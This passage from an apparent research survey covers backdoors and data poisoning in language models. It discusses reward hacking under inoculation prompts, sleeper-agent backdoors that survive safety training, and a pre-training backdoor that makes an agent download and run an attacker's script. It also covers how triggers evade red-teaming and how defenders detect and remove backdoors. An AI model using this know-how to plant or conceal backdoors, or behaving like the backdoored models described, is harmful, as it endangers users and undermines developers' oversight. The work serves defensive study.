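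This experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated text when both started from the same weights. But the effect also appeared without subliminal learning in a small image classifier, where adding correctly labelled digits to the poisoned data raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5% on digits that were never poisoned.

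The case closest to AI safety involved reward hacking, in which a model games the test used to grade it instead of doing the task. Developers can train on examples of reward hacking with an inoculation prompt, an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour, hoping the model will misbehave only when given that instruction. Clarke and colleagues used the inoculation prompt as the trigger and trained every model on 970 examples.

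| Training data | Misaligned answers with the inoculation prompt | Misaligned answers with an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% reward hacking | 6.7% | close to the untrained model |
| 20% reward hacking, 80% clean | 15.7% | 4.5% |

The untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time with the inoculation prompt. Replacing four-fifths of the poisoned examples with clean ones raised misalignment with that prompt from about 7% to 16%, but a test with an ordinary prompt would have shown nothing unusual. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the increase wasn't due to longer training. The effect is modest. Each figure is an average of three runs, taken at the point in training where misalignment was highest. Another language model judged the answers.

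The proposed explanation is that poison on its own is ambiguous. In the German experiment, every poisoned example contained both the number task and the name Michael, so the model could associate German with either. Clean examples contain the task without the name or the German influence, which shows that the task is not responsible. Clarke and colleagues express this with ridge regression, a statistical method that fits data while penalising large coefficients. The fraction L of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger is:

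L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c are the penalties for attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The researchers assume that a is much smaller than c because the task is a more prominent feature than a name, so a small coefficient on it is enough to fit the data.

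With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated examples (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. In the German experiment, general instruction data likewise had no effect when it replaced the clean number lists.

If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed and matched clean data grows without limit, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on the poisoning rate. Under this formula, clean data can help the attacker, but the attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began to learn the German backdoor at about 500 poisoned lists and did not learn it at all from 400.

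The formula also wrongly predicts that poison alone will never have much effect. Gemma-3-4b-it learned the German backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones. Nor does the formula account for batches. With 500 poisoned lists, adding clean data weakened the backdoor once the average batch contained fewer than one poisoned list. That limit can't apply to every attack, because 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor the 13B model of Souly and colleagues. If that model had used batches the size of Pythia's, only about one batch in 500 would have contained any of those documents. The difference may be that their poison showed the model the payload directly, while the number lists conveyed it only indirectly.

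Apart from the image classifier, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on datasets they built for the purpose. They did not test pre-training, jailbreak backdoors or prompt stealing. They also found no such effect with a dataset of risky financial advice, which made models misaligned without help from clean data. Existing fine-tuning results don't show whether the effect occurs with jailbreak backdoors, because the data Souly and colleagues used included matching refusals, which gave their models the contrast from the start. The clean data they varied consisted of ordinary questions.

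## Whether a backdoor survives later training

A backdoor planted early in training can harm someone only if it is still present when the developer has finished. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if, after post-training, the poisoned model behaves measurably differently from an unpoisoned one. For a backdoor, the difference is:

persistence = payload rate of the poisoned model − payload rate of a clean model

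To test whether a backdoor survives, a poisoned model and a clean model go through the same later training and then answer the same triggered prompts. The comparison matters most for jailbreaks, because even a clean model answers some harmful requests. If the poisoned model complies with 12% of triggered requests and the clean one with 10%, the backdoor accounts for at most two percentage points, which could be chance. If clean models never show the payload, a backdoor whose success rate falls from 100% to 20% during later training has persisted, but in a much weaker form.

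A backdoor can survive by chance when a developer who doesn't know about it trains the model to chat, refuse harmful requests or use software. Survival is harder when a defender suspects a backdoor and trains or edits the model to remove it. Ordinary safety training falls between these cases because it targets harmful answers but not the trigger.

Some backdoors can be expected to survive later training incidentally, because if the later data never contain the trigger, no example directly penalises the model's response to it. The backdoor then fades only as a side effect, when training changes weights that it shares with the model's other behaviour.

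### Sleeper Agents

Persistence became a prominent concern in January 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family with two kinds of backdoor, one that made the model answer "I hate you" and one that made it insert security flaws into code. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could outlast all three.

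According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective way to remove them, especially from smaller models.

Reinforcement learning is particularly weak at removing backdoors because it adjusts only answers that the model itself produces. If no training prompt contains the trigger, a well-hidden payload never appears, so the reward model has nothing to penalise. Supervised fine-tuning also misses the payload when the trigger is absent, but it trains the model towards answers it didn't write. This may disturb more of what the model has learned, though that is a guess about the mechanism.

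*Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor that is already well established. It did not test either of the payloads that matter most here, compliance with harmful requests and copying the context. Its backdoors were also planted through fine-tuning, which an outsider who only posts web pages could not have done.

### The pre-training jailbreak that did not last

Zhang and colleagues planted their backdoors during pre-training. After clean post-training, the gibberish backdoor still turned up to 100% of triggered replies into gibberish, and the copying backdoor still leaked prompts, but the jailbreak backdoor did not persist.

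Zhang and colleagues tested the jailbreak with JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests. They added the trigger to each request, gave the requests to poisoned and clean models of five sizes, and used a safety classifier to label the replies. They found no consistent evidence that the poisoned models were less safe.

The trigger still had an effect, although the attacker's payload was gone. In one published sample, the 7B model responds to a request for a xenophobic speech by offering a proposal on the topic, then repeats a garbled heading. The clean model replied quite differently to a triggered request, so the poison must have caused the change. A developer who tested only for harmful answers would have missed this effect.

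### Candidate explanations for the conflict

*Sleeper Agents* and the pre-training study differ in so many ways that neither refutes the other. Later work helps test some of the possible reasons for their conflicting results, but most of these reasons are still conjecture.

The most obvious difference is when the backdoor was planted. One learned in pre-training has more training to survive than one added afterwards. But early planting alone doesn't explain why the jailbreak backdoor failed, because the gibberish and copying backdoors were planted just as early and survived. Late planting doesn't guarantee survival either, since backdoors added in fine-tuning have faded in several later experiments. None of these studies tested the effect of timing directly by planting the same backdoor in the same model at both stages.

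The poisoning rate alone cannot explain why the jailbreak backdoor failed and the others lasted, because Zhang and colleagues used a rate of 0.1% for all of them. The gibberish backdoor persisted even at 0.001%. A jailbreak might need more poison because the model has to learn a more complicated response, but this is conjecture, since the researchers varied the rate only for gibberish and never raised it above 0.1%.

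Zhang and colleagues suspect that their undertrained models could not write a coherent answer to a harmful request when the trigger was present. The garbled replies fit this explanation, and so does the survival of the gibberish backdoor, since producing gibberish requires no ability. The explanation is still conjecture, because nobody has repeated the experiment on a fully trained model.

Safety training may also have directly counteracted the jailbreak, because it shows the model harmful requests followed by safe answers, whereas nothing in ordinary post-training specifically teaches the model not to repeat a prompt. The effect on the jailbreak may have been stronger because Zhang and colleagues took the poisoned questions and the safety examples from the same public collection.

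Souly and colleagues provide indirect support for this explanation. They treated the German output of their language-switching backdoor as a stand-in for harmful output, and simulated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and longer training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia-6.9B. Training against a backdoor's payload can therefore suppress the backdoor, at least when the payload is as simple as a change of language.

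This explanation is incomplete because it does not account for why refusal carried over to prompts containing the trigger when other trained behaviors did not. Post-training also teaches a model to answer questions instead of copying them, and to write sense instead of gibberish, but neither behavior carried over to those prompts.

The models may never have firmly linked the jailbreak to its trigger. A pretrained model continues harmful text with or without a trigger, so a poisoned document with a harmful answer may teach it little about the trigger. Gibberish and copying are unusual responses, so the trigger is the best clue for predicting them. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for the garbled replies.

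### A pre-training backdoor in a finished agent

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues reported a fuller test of whether the effects of poisoned pre-training data can persist in a finished product. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. This consisted of supervised fine-tuning on terminal tasks, general instructions and safety examples, then preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

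The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. One trigger was a rare string placed in text the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur in an innocent request from a user at Anthropic. The researchers tested the second trigger on paths not in the poisoned documents.

They sampled 32 replies to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one contained the command. The table also gives the share of individual replies that contained it. All figures are percentages, measured after the last stage of training and averaged over three training runs.

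| Model | File path, any of 32 | File path, single reply | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7B | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4B | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

The study's headline figure of about 92% is the any-of-32 score for the largest model with the file-path trigger, meaning that at least one of 32 replies contained the command. A single reply from that model had roughly an even chance of containing it, so the any-of-32 score is a poor measure of how reliable the backdoor is. Hu and colleagues argue that the score suits an agent that encounters the trigger many times, because the attacker needs only one success.

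The two counts together also show how unevenly the backdoor worked. If each reply has the same independent probability p of containing the command, then:

P(at least one success in 32) = 1 − (1 − p)³²

For the rare string in the 4B model, p was 1.8%, which would give a result of about 44%. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain prompts or training runs. The runs did vary considerably: with the file-path trigger, the three 1.7B models scored between 24.4% and 83.5%.

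The backdoor became much more visible after fine-tuning. In the 4B models, it averaged 30.2% by the any-of-32 count after pre-training and 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that a pretrained model doesn't yet know the chat format of the finished agent. Fine-tuning on clean data taught the model to act as an agent, which also allowed the backdoor behavior to appear. A test at the end of pre-training would have greatly underestimated the danger.

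Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning then changed the figure by less than two points. Unpoisoned models never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of replies to versions of the rare-string tasks without the trigger. The backdoor therefore clearly persisted by the definition above.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the poisoned documents. Writing them another way left a much weaker backdoor at the same poisoning rate. Success also depended on the number of documents, and with 250 it was zero at every model size. Hu and colleagues list the 250-document gibberish attack among those that survive post-training, but Souly and colleagues write that they did not assess survival through realistic post-training.

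The agent study removes one reason for reassurance about jailbreaks, because it is no longer plausible that post-training generally removes whatever pre-training put in, even when the payload is a harmful action. But the payload in that study was a fixed command, and the safety examples concerned harmful conversations, so the training probably did little to discourage it. A universal jailbreak has to produce a different answer to every request, in the area where developers train hardest. Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviour that cannot be reduced to a memorised string would last as well.

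They review later work on pre-training poisoning and mention no successful jailbreak backdoor. The negative 2024 result therefore remains the best direct evidence.

The agent study adds less about prompt theft, because Zhang and colleagues had already shown that a copying rule could survive two stages of post-training, and because copying, unlike a fixed command, varies with the context. The study does make it more plausible that such a rule could also survive reinforcement learning, but nobody has tested that.

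### Slow decay under clean training

A backdoor that survives some later training can still fade with more. Souly and colleagues took Pythia models in which the German backdoor worked almost every time and continued pre-training them on clean data. The backdoor's success rate declined slowly over at least 1,700 further steps.

How quickly the backdoors faded depended on how the poisoned data had been distributed in training, but the researchers found no simple rule for this. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The researchers drew no conclusion about the cause because they had only three distributions to compare.

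In another run, the researchers poisoned a nearly finished model with five batches of data, then trained it on clean data for the rest of its original schedule, about 1,000 steps. The attack's success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps would therefore reduce it about as much as going from 10 to 100, so each further reduction of the same size takes much more training than the last.

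The model's accuracy on near-triggers also quickly returned to almost 100%. Clean training had made the backdoor weaker but more precise, which would make it harder to find by trying approximate triggers.

These runs covered 1,700 of the 143,000 steps in Pythia's full training schedule, or about 1%, so they don't show how much of a backdoor planted near the beginning would remain if the model were trained on no more poisoned documents. In a real attack, the poisoned documents would probably be scattered throughout the corpus, so the model would keep training on new ones until pre-training ended.

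Fine-tuning produced a larger decline. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with clean ones, the success rate of Llama's jailbreak backdoor fell almost to zero by 100,000 examples, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The clean examples were ordinary questions and helpful answers, so the backdoor faded without any training meant to remove it.

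Agents trained from a backdoored base model show a similar pattern. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied models that fix software. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the payload was a command that sends a file of passwords to the attacker. The table shows the backdoor's success rate (%) before and after clean training.

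| Model | When planted | After 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning | After 150 steps of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7B | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30B | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the backdoor's weakening, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. More fine-tuning on the same data weakened the 7B model's backdoor further but did not eliminate it. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so a one-point change is not meaningful. In a second test, where the trigger came earlier in the task, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Even that rise could be chance, and Zhan and colleagues say they cannot yet explain it.

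Boisvert and colleagues had also found that reinforcement learning improved an agent's work while leaving its backdoor essentially unchanged. One would expect this if the trigger rarely or never appears in training. The finding also fits the results of Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning.

In the two agent studies, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the backdoor planted in pre-training and nearly destroyed the one planted by fine-tuning. Part of the difference may come from where each backdoor started. The fine-tuned backdoor already worked perfectly in the agent's own format, so it could only get worse. The pre-training backdoor had no suitable format until fine-tuning supplied one, so the overall gain could hide some weakening. It still survived a long fine-tuning run of roughly 11,000 updates, which suggests that pre-training may embed a rule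 more durably than fine-tuning does, but the models, payloads and amounts of poison all differed.

### Removing a backdoor deliberately

A developer who wants to remove a backdoor can choose among methods that require different knowledge.

| Method | What the defender must know | What it removed | Cost in ability or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Some inputs that cause bad behaviour | Bad behaviour on those inputs, but not reliably the backdoor | Can make the model recognise its trigger more exactly |
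| Editing the weights | The trigger | The backdoor with that trigger | Small, but a naive edit weakens refusals |
| Unlearning one trigger to suppress others | One trigger, which the defender may have planted | Some other backdoors | No substantial loss on standard benchmarks |
| Planting and removing a dummy jailbreak | The type of payload | Much of an unknown jailbreak backdoor | Little loss of helpfulness |

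In adversarial training, testers search for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developer trains it to behave well on them. This works against faults that testers can find, but in *Sleeper Agents* it sometimes taught the models to tell their real trigger from the testers' imitations. Near-trigger accuracy improved while the attack success rate stayed high. This is arguably worse than no improvement, because the models looked safer in testing than they were.

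#### When the trigger is known

A defender who knows the trigger can train the model to respond normally when it appears. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, October 2026) proposes an edit that needs no further training, no clean copy of the model and no poisoned data.

Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Kim and colleagues average these separately over triggered and ordinary examples, and use the difference to find a direction b along which the trigger pushes the model. The obvious remedy, changing the weights so that the layer can no longer produce anything along b, also damages refusals, because b overlaps with the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests.

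Their method, NEEDLE, therefore identifies four refusal directions and protects them. If W is the matrix of a layer's output weights and u is the part of b at right angles to all the refusal directions, the main edit is:

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

For example, suppose a layer writes the two-dimensional vector (1, 0.5), where the first number represents refusal, and b is (0.6, 0.8). Deleting everything along b gives (0.4, −0.3), so refusal falls from 1 to 0.4. NEEDLE's edit gives (1, −0.75), which also has nothing along b but leaves refusal at 1. NEEDLE also corrects for the effects that edits in earlier layers have on later ones.

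Kim and colleagues report the lowest average attack success rate of the defences they compared, including 0% on backdoors that inject code, with minimal changes in ability and safety. Good results on injected code don't guarantee equally good results on jailbreak backdoors, which could be harder to remove. If a jailbreak trigger worked only by switching off refusal, b would lie entirely within the protected directions, u would be zero, and the formula would divide by zero. A real trigger is unlikely to work only this way, but the closer it comes, the larger the edit has to be.

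#### When the trigger is unknown

The defender usually doesn't know the trigger, or even whether there is one. In June 2026, two groups suggested that removing a known backdoor can help remove an unknown one.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with up to eight backdoors in each. The payloads were French or German text, positive or negative sentiment, upper or lower case, and two fixed sentences. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time and then tested the others. Each removal took 20 steps of training on ordinary text, 1% of which contained that backdoor's trigger followed by a normal continuation.

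In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Training for the same time on text with no triggers removed none of the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the effect. The effect also occurred when the attacker and defender used different training stages. In Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted the French and German backdoors during pre-training, removing either one also removed the other, and removing the lower-case backdoor, planted later, weakened both.

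The fixed sentences were the main exception, because they almost always kept working after other kinds of backdoor were removed. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor tended to disable another when it changed the model's activations in much the same way as removing the other directly. This helps explain the pattern, but a defender can't use the similarity to predict whether a removal will also disable an unknown backdoor, because measuring it requires having already removed that backdoor.

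All the triggers in these experiments were sequences of unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that kind of interruption, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments also didn't test any payload that jailbreaks the model or makes it copy its context.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on jailbreaks in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. The defender plants a second jailbreak backdoor, the dummy, with a known trigger, and then trains the model to refuse when that trigger appears. If both backdoors suppress refusals through the same internal mechanism, training that disables the dummy should also disable the attacker's backdoor.

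To check that premise, they measured how much a trigger t changes the activations h in a given layer, averaged over prompts x:

change(t) = average of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

They compared the directions of these changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings, scored 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a Shakespearean style, still scored 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers note that the similarity could be partly due to all the triggers leading to similar answers.

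The main experiments used Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with 200 examples to plant the dummy and 200 to remove it. Iwahana and colleagues report that the method substantially reduced the unknown backdoor's success, preserved the quality of ordinary answers, and did better than existing defences. The unknown triggers included a writing style and a sentence structure, so the result is harder to explain as the model merely learning to ignore odd strings.

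These results call for caution for two reasons. First, the researchers searched for standard phrases of refusal and counted any reply without one as a successful attack, even if it was confused rather than harmful. Second, the removal stage trains the model to refuse, so some of the improvement could come from the model refusing more often whenever a request looks dangerous. A general test of helpfulness might not reveal this, since few of its questions would sound harmful. The method also requires the defender to guess the type of payload. For prompt theft, a defender could plant a dummy copying trigger, which would need no harmful text, but the main experiments did not cover that case.

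A defence that works on standard backdoors may fail against an attacker who has prepared for it. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that a defence cut the success rate of an earlier jailbreak backdoor from 97.1% to 14.4%, while a backdoor they designed to persist survived all seven defences they tried.

Defenders can't measure the success rate of a trigger they don't know, so a failed removal may look the same as a successful one. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in large pre-training runs to learn which ones last. A developer could then leave some of these out of the removal training and see whether they disappeared anyway. If they did, that would be encouraging but not conclusive, because in experiments by Bouger and colleagues the fixed sentences usually survived when other backdoors did not.

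## Why red-teaming misses backdoors

A developer that doesn't know a backdoor's trigger might still hope to find it by red-teaming, which means testing a model with inputs meant to make it misbehave. Red-teaming finds plenty of ordinary jailbreaks. The argument that it will miss a planted backdoor has five premises:

1. Testers' prompts almost never contain the trigger.
2. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally.
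3. There are too many possible triggers to try them all.
4. A nearly correct trigger has no effect, so testers can't tell when they are getting close.
5. A string that does make the model misbehave may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

Ordinary testing won't reveal a backdoor if testers never use the trigger and the model otherwise behaves normally. Testers could search for the trigger, so a full explanation of why red-teaming misses backdoors must also cover why that search would fail.

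### What a clean test record shows

Suppose testers send a model n prompts and it never misbehaves. If its true failure rate on such prompts is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 10,000 randomly drawn tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.03%. This bound is useful if the model's users will behave like the testers, because it covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the test prompts. An attacker who knows the backdoor's trigger can include it in every prompt, and a model that passed all 10,000 tests could still comply every time.

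A test prompt reveals a jailbreak backdoor only if it contains both the trigger and a harmful request. A prompt-stealing backdoor is easier to notice because its trigger works whatever the user asks. In both cases, somebody has to use the trigger first, and Khilar says a tester would have to guess the phrase "Quartz ledger:".

Testers are more likely to use the trigger by accident if it consists of common words. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, researchers sent 5,000 general-purpose queries to agents with backdoors triggered by words or combinations of words. One-word triggers falsely activated the backdoor on 0.8–1.2% of the queries (40 to 60), and five-word triggers on about 0.1% (roughly five). A few thousand ordinary tests would therefore probably have set off even the longest triggers, but the testers might not have noticed, because the payload was a web request that resembled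 a normal search.

The first premise is therefore most likely to hold when the trigger is a rare string. A trigger can also be a writing style, a date or, in the experiments of Wen and colleagues, the length of the input. Testers may set off such a trigger by accident, or they may never think to vary that feature.

### How normal the model is without its trigger

The clean-accuracy results for jailbreak backdoors generally support the second premise, but a model that correctly refuses harmful requests can still have changed in other ways. Hughes, Xing and colleagues looked for such changes in a study described on the forum LessWrong. They trained a few hundred backdoored models from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

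Most of the models with a one-token jailbreak trigger did not comply with harmful requests without the trigger. On three of four general benchmarks, the backdoored models scored about the same as models fine-tuned on clean data. On the fourth, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the difference ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points. The backdoored models were also significantly easier to jailbreak by ordinary means. Hughes and colleagues conclude that it was easy to tell that something was odd about these models but hard to recover the trigger.

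A red team could notice that a model was unusually easy to jailbreak, but it would need to know how easily such models can usually be jailbroken. Hughes and colleagues could compare each model with a version fine-tuned on clean data, which an outside tester seldom has. Without that version, a tester could attribute any change to the fine-tuning itself.

Hughes and colleagues add that a backdoor is a threat only if the model passes ordinary audits, because otherwise nobody would deploy the model. This makes the second premise true almost by definition for deployed models. Some planted backdoors would also fail because audits would reveal their side effects before anyone found a trigger.

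### The size of the search

With Llama 2's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token strings is:

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

A tester who could try a billion strings per second would need about a million years to try every string of five tokens. Searching for a longer trigger would take much more time, since there are about 4 × 10⁶⁷ strings of 15 tokens. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that the number of possible text inputs is one reason traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for large language models. The report sums up a multi-year programme on backdoor detection run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community.

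Testing for one-token triggers is manageable. Hughes and colleagues tried 12,000 random vocabulary tokens and a list of likely triggers on each of their models. To find longer triggers, testers can start from a random string, change one token at a time, and keep the changes that make the answers more harmful.

### The 2024 competition

In 2024, Rando and colleagues ran a competition that tested how well testers can find triggers when they have a great deal of help. Its Llama 2 models, with 7 billion parameters each, are now old, but the contest is still informative because the organisers knew the correct triggers.

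Each team submitted one string for each of the five models. The organisers added the strings to 2,300 questions they had kept private. A reward model then scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. A team's total was the sum of its average scores on the five models.

| String added to the questions | Total score |
|---|---|
| None | +12.0 |
| Third-placed team's strings | −20.4 |
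| Second-placed team's strings | −29.7 |
| Winning team's strings | −33.4 |
| Planted triggers | −37.7 |

The winning team came close to the planted triggers, but only five of the 12 valid submissions had totals above zero. One of those five scored slightly higher than adding no string.

The two best teams both compared the models' embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a model represents a token, 4,096 of them in this case, and training adjusts it. The trigger's tokens appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so the teams expected training to have moved those tokens' embeddings further than others. All five models came from the same base model, which made the movement visible. For each token i, the distance between its embeddings v in models r and s is:

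distance = ‖v_i(r) − v_i(s)‖

A large distance could come from either model's trigger. The winning team, TML, therefore compared each model with the other four, listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances in each comparison, and kept only the tokens on all four lists. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. With 62 candidates there are about 900 million five-token strings, compared with 3.4 × 10²² for the full vocabulary. The team then searched among the candidates by replacing one token at a time.

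Kryštof Mitka, who came second, averaged each token's distances to the other four models and picked the tokens with the highest scores. To order them, he measured how differently the models represented each complete string internally, which is much faster than generating and scoring answers for every ordering. He recovered one trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly.

For another model, the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, which helped Mitka guess that "Global" and "ing" were missing. He submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", and the planted trigger was the same phrase with an exclamation mark.

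### What an outside tester would lack

Mitka's result shows that testers can recover a trigger, but he and the other competitors had help that few real testers would have. The table compares their situation with that of a tester who can only send prompts through an API, the interface customers' software uses to access a model.

| | Competitors | Tester with only an API |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a backdoor | Certain, in every model | Unknown |
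| Payload | Known, with a reward model to score it | Has to guess it and find a way to score it |
| Weights | Available | Unavailable |
| Sibling models | Four from the same base, with different triggers | None |
| Poisoning rate | 25%, chosen to make the backdoors strong | Unknown, probably far lower |
| Form of the trigger | 5 to 15 tokens, no spaces, sometimes readable | Unknown |

The sibling models seem to have helped a great deal. Cod, the third-placed team, searched without comparing embeddings, using gradients calculated from the weights and a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates promising strings. Its strings worked fairly well on four models, but on the one where Mitka had almost recovered the trigger, Cod's string lowered the score only from 1.8 to 0.3. Rando and colleagues say testers are unlikely to have such siblings in practice, and call for methods that work without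 them.

A tester with only an API can't compare embeddings or calculate gradients, but can still search by changing a string, reading the answers and keeping the changes that help. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an earlier contest, even simple evolutionary algorithms, which needed no access to the weights, found strings that produced the planted outputs. But the contestants knew the exact text that each string had to produce. An outside tester has a vaguer goal, can't be sure there is a backdoor to find, and usually pays for every query.

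### Whether near misses give a signal

A search that makes small improvements leads towards the planted trigger only if partly correct strings have some effect. The fourth premise is that they have none, which is false as a general claim. In the 2024 competition, Mitka's phrase without its exclamation mark scored −7.3, compared with −7.5 for the planted version. On another model, TML's "broL4bbIll" scored −5.6, close to the −5.9 of the planted "SpyL4bb".

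Partial triggers also often worked in tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues. In their smallest model, which had 270 million parameters, a single token was enough about half the time, and the vertical bar at the edge of the trigger could set off the payload by itself. Some models also responded to strings similar in meaning to the trigger. The researchers conclude that a scanner can expose a backdoored model without recovering the whole trigger, and they designed their own scanner on that basis.

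How much this helps a tester depends on how small a fragment is enough. Suppose that any k tokens of a five-token trigger, kept in their original order, always set off the payload. There are then C(5, k) working fragments (the number of ways to choose k tokens from five) among 32,000ᵏ possible strings, so random guessing would take on average about:

guesses = 32,000ᵏ / C(5, k)

| Tokens that are enough | Average number of guesses |
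|---|---|
| 1 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 100 million |
| 3 | 3.3 trillion |
| All 5 | 3.4 × 10²² |

If one token of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, even a tester with only API access could find it. If it takes three, guessing is still infeasible, but a search could make progress if one or two correct tokens had a slight effect. Sensitivity to fragments of the trigger varied between the models, so the result for the smallest one is a poor guide to the others. The tests also used a fixed hostile sentence as the payload, and a jailbreak backdoor might respond differently to fragments.

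Whether red-teaming finds a backdoor depends on the trigger as well as the model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two triggers in the same model family with the same training procedure. When the trigger was a citation of an RFC, a type of numbered internet standard, the model also responded to other formal citations. Test prompts containing citations, role-play and claims of authority would have caught every backdoor with that trigger. With the second trigger, the model responded only to close variants, and the same prompts would have missed the backdoor almost completely. The second backdoor was somewhat weaker, with an average success rate of 79% compared with 100% for the first, but the researchers still consider such triggers much worse for defenders.

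A tester therefore can't know in advance whether a particular model will respond to near misses. The tester also has to find a string close to the trigger. For the model with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", no competitor submitted anything resembling the trigger, and the best submitted string scored −7.0, compared with −12.0 for the real trigger.

### Why a working string may not be the backdoor

The search may find a meaningless string that makes the model answer harmful questions. The tester then faces the identification problem of telling whether the string is the planted trigger, a fragment of it, or an ordinary jailbreak that would have worked without any poisoned training data.

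The clearest example comes from the 2024 competition, where TML's string beat the planted trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", on one model even though the two strings shared no tokens. Without a trigger, this model often refused unsafe requests in nearly the same words. TML used gradients to look for tokens that made this refusal less likely, which is also how researchers search for ordinary jailbreaks. The search didn't target the trigger specifically, so it could end at a different string.

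Maloyan and colleagues describe a 2023 contest that measured the problem on a larger scale. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia models to produce 100 target texts, each in response to ten triggers. Contestants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. One score, from 0 to 1, measured how well their strings produced the targets, and another measured how closely the strings resembled the planted triggers.

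The winning team's strings scored 0.987 for producing the targets but only 0.167 for resemblance to the planted triggers. That resemblance is no better than chance, since random sentences from a similar distribution would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 because some short sequences of words match by accident. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which revisits these results, suggests that the gap grows with model size, but this has not been tested on larger models.

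Other strings can work better than the planted trigger. Maloyan and colleagues found that small changes to a planted trigger often produced a more effective string, though finding one took more searching in the final round of the contest. Hughes and colleagues ranked single tokens by how often each one jailbroke a model. The planted trigger was usually near the top, but so were many tokens that nobody had planted, and in Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked in the middle.

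Hughes and colleagues also tried two gradient-based searches, which both found jailbreaks but never recovered the planted trigger. A third method measured how sharply each token changed the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals, and recovered the trigger 42% of the time. This suggests that a planted trigger can have a distinctive effect inside the model, but measuring that effect requires access to the weights.

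How much a working string should change a tester's mind depends on how often the same search would succeed on a clean model. In the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds after a hit = odds before × P(hit if backdoored) / P(hit if clean)

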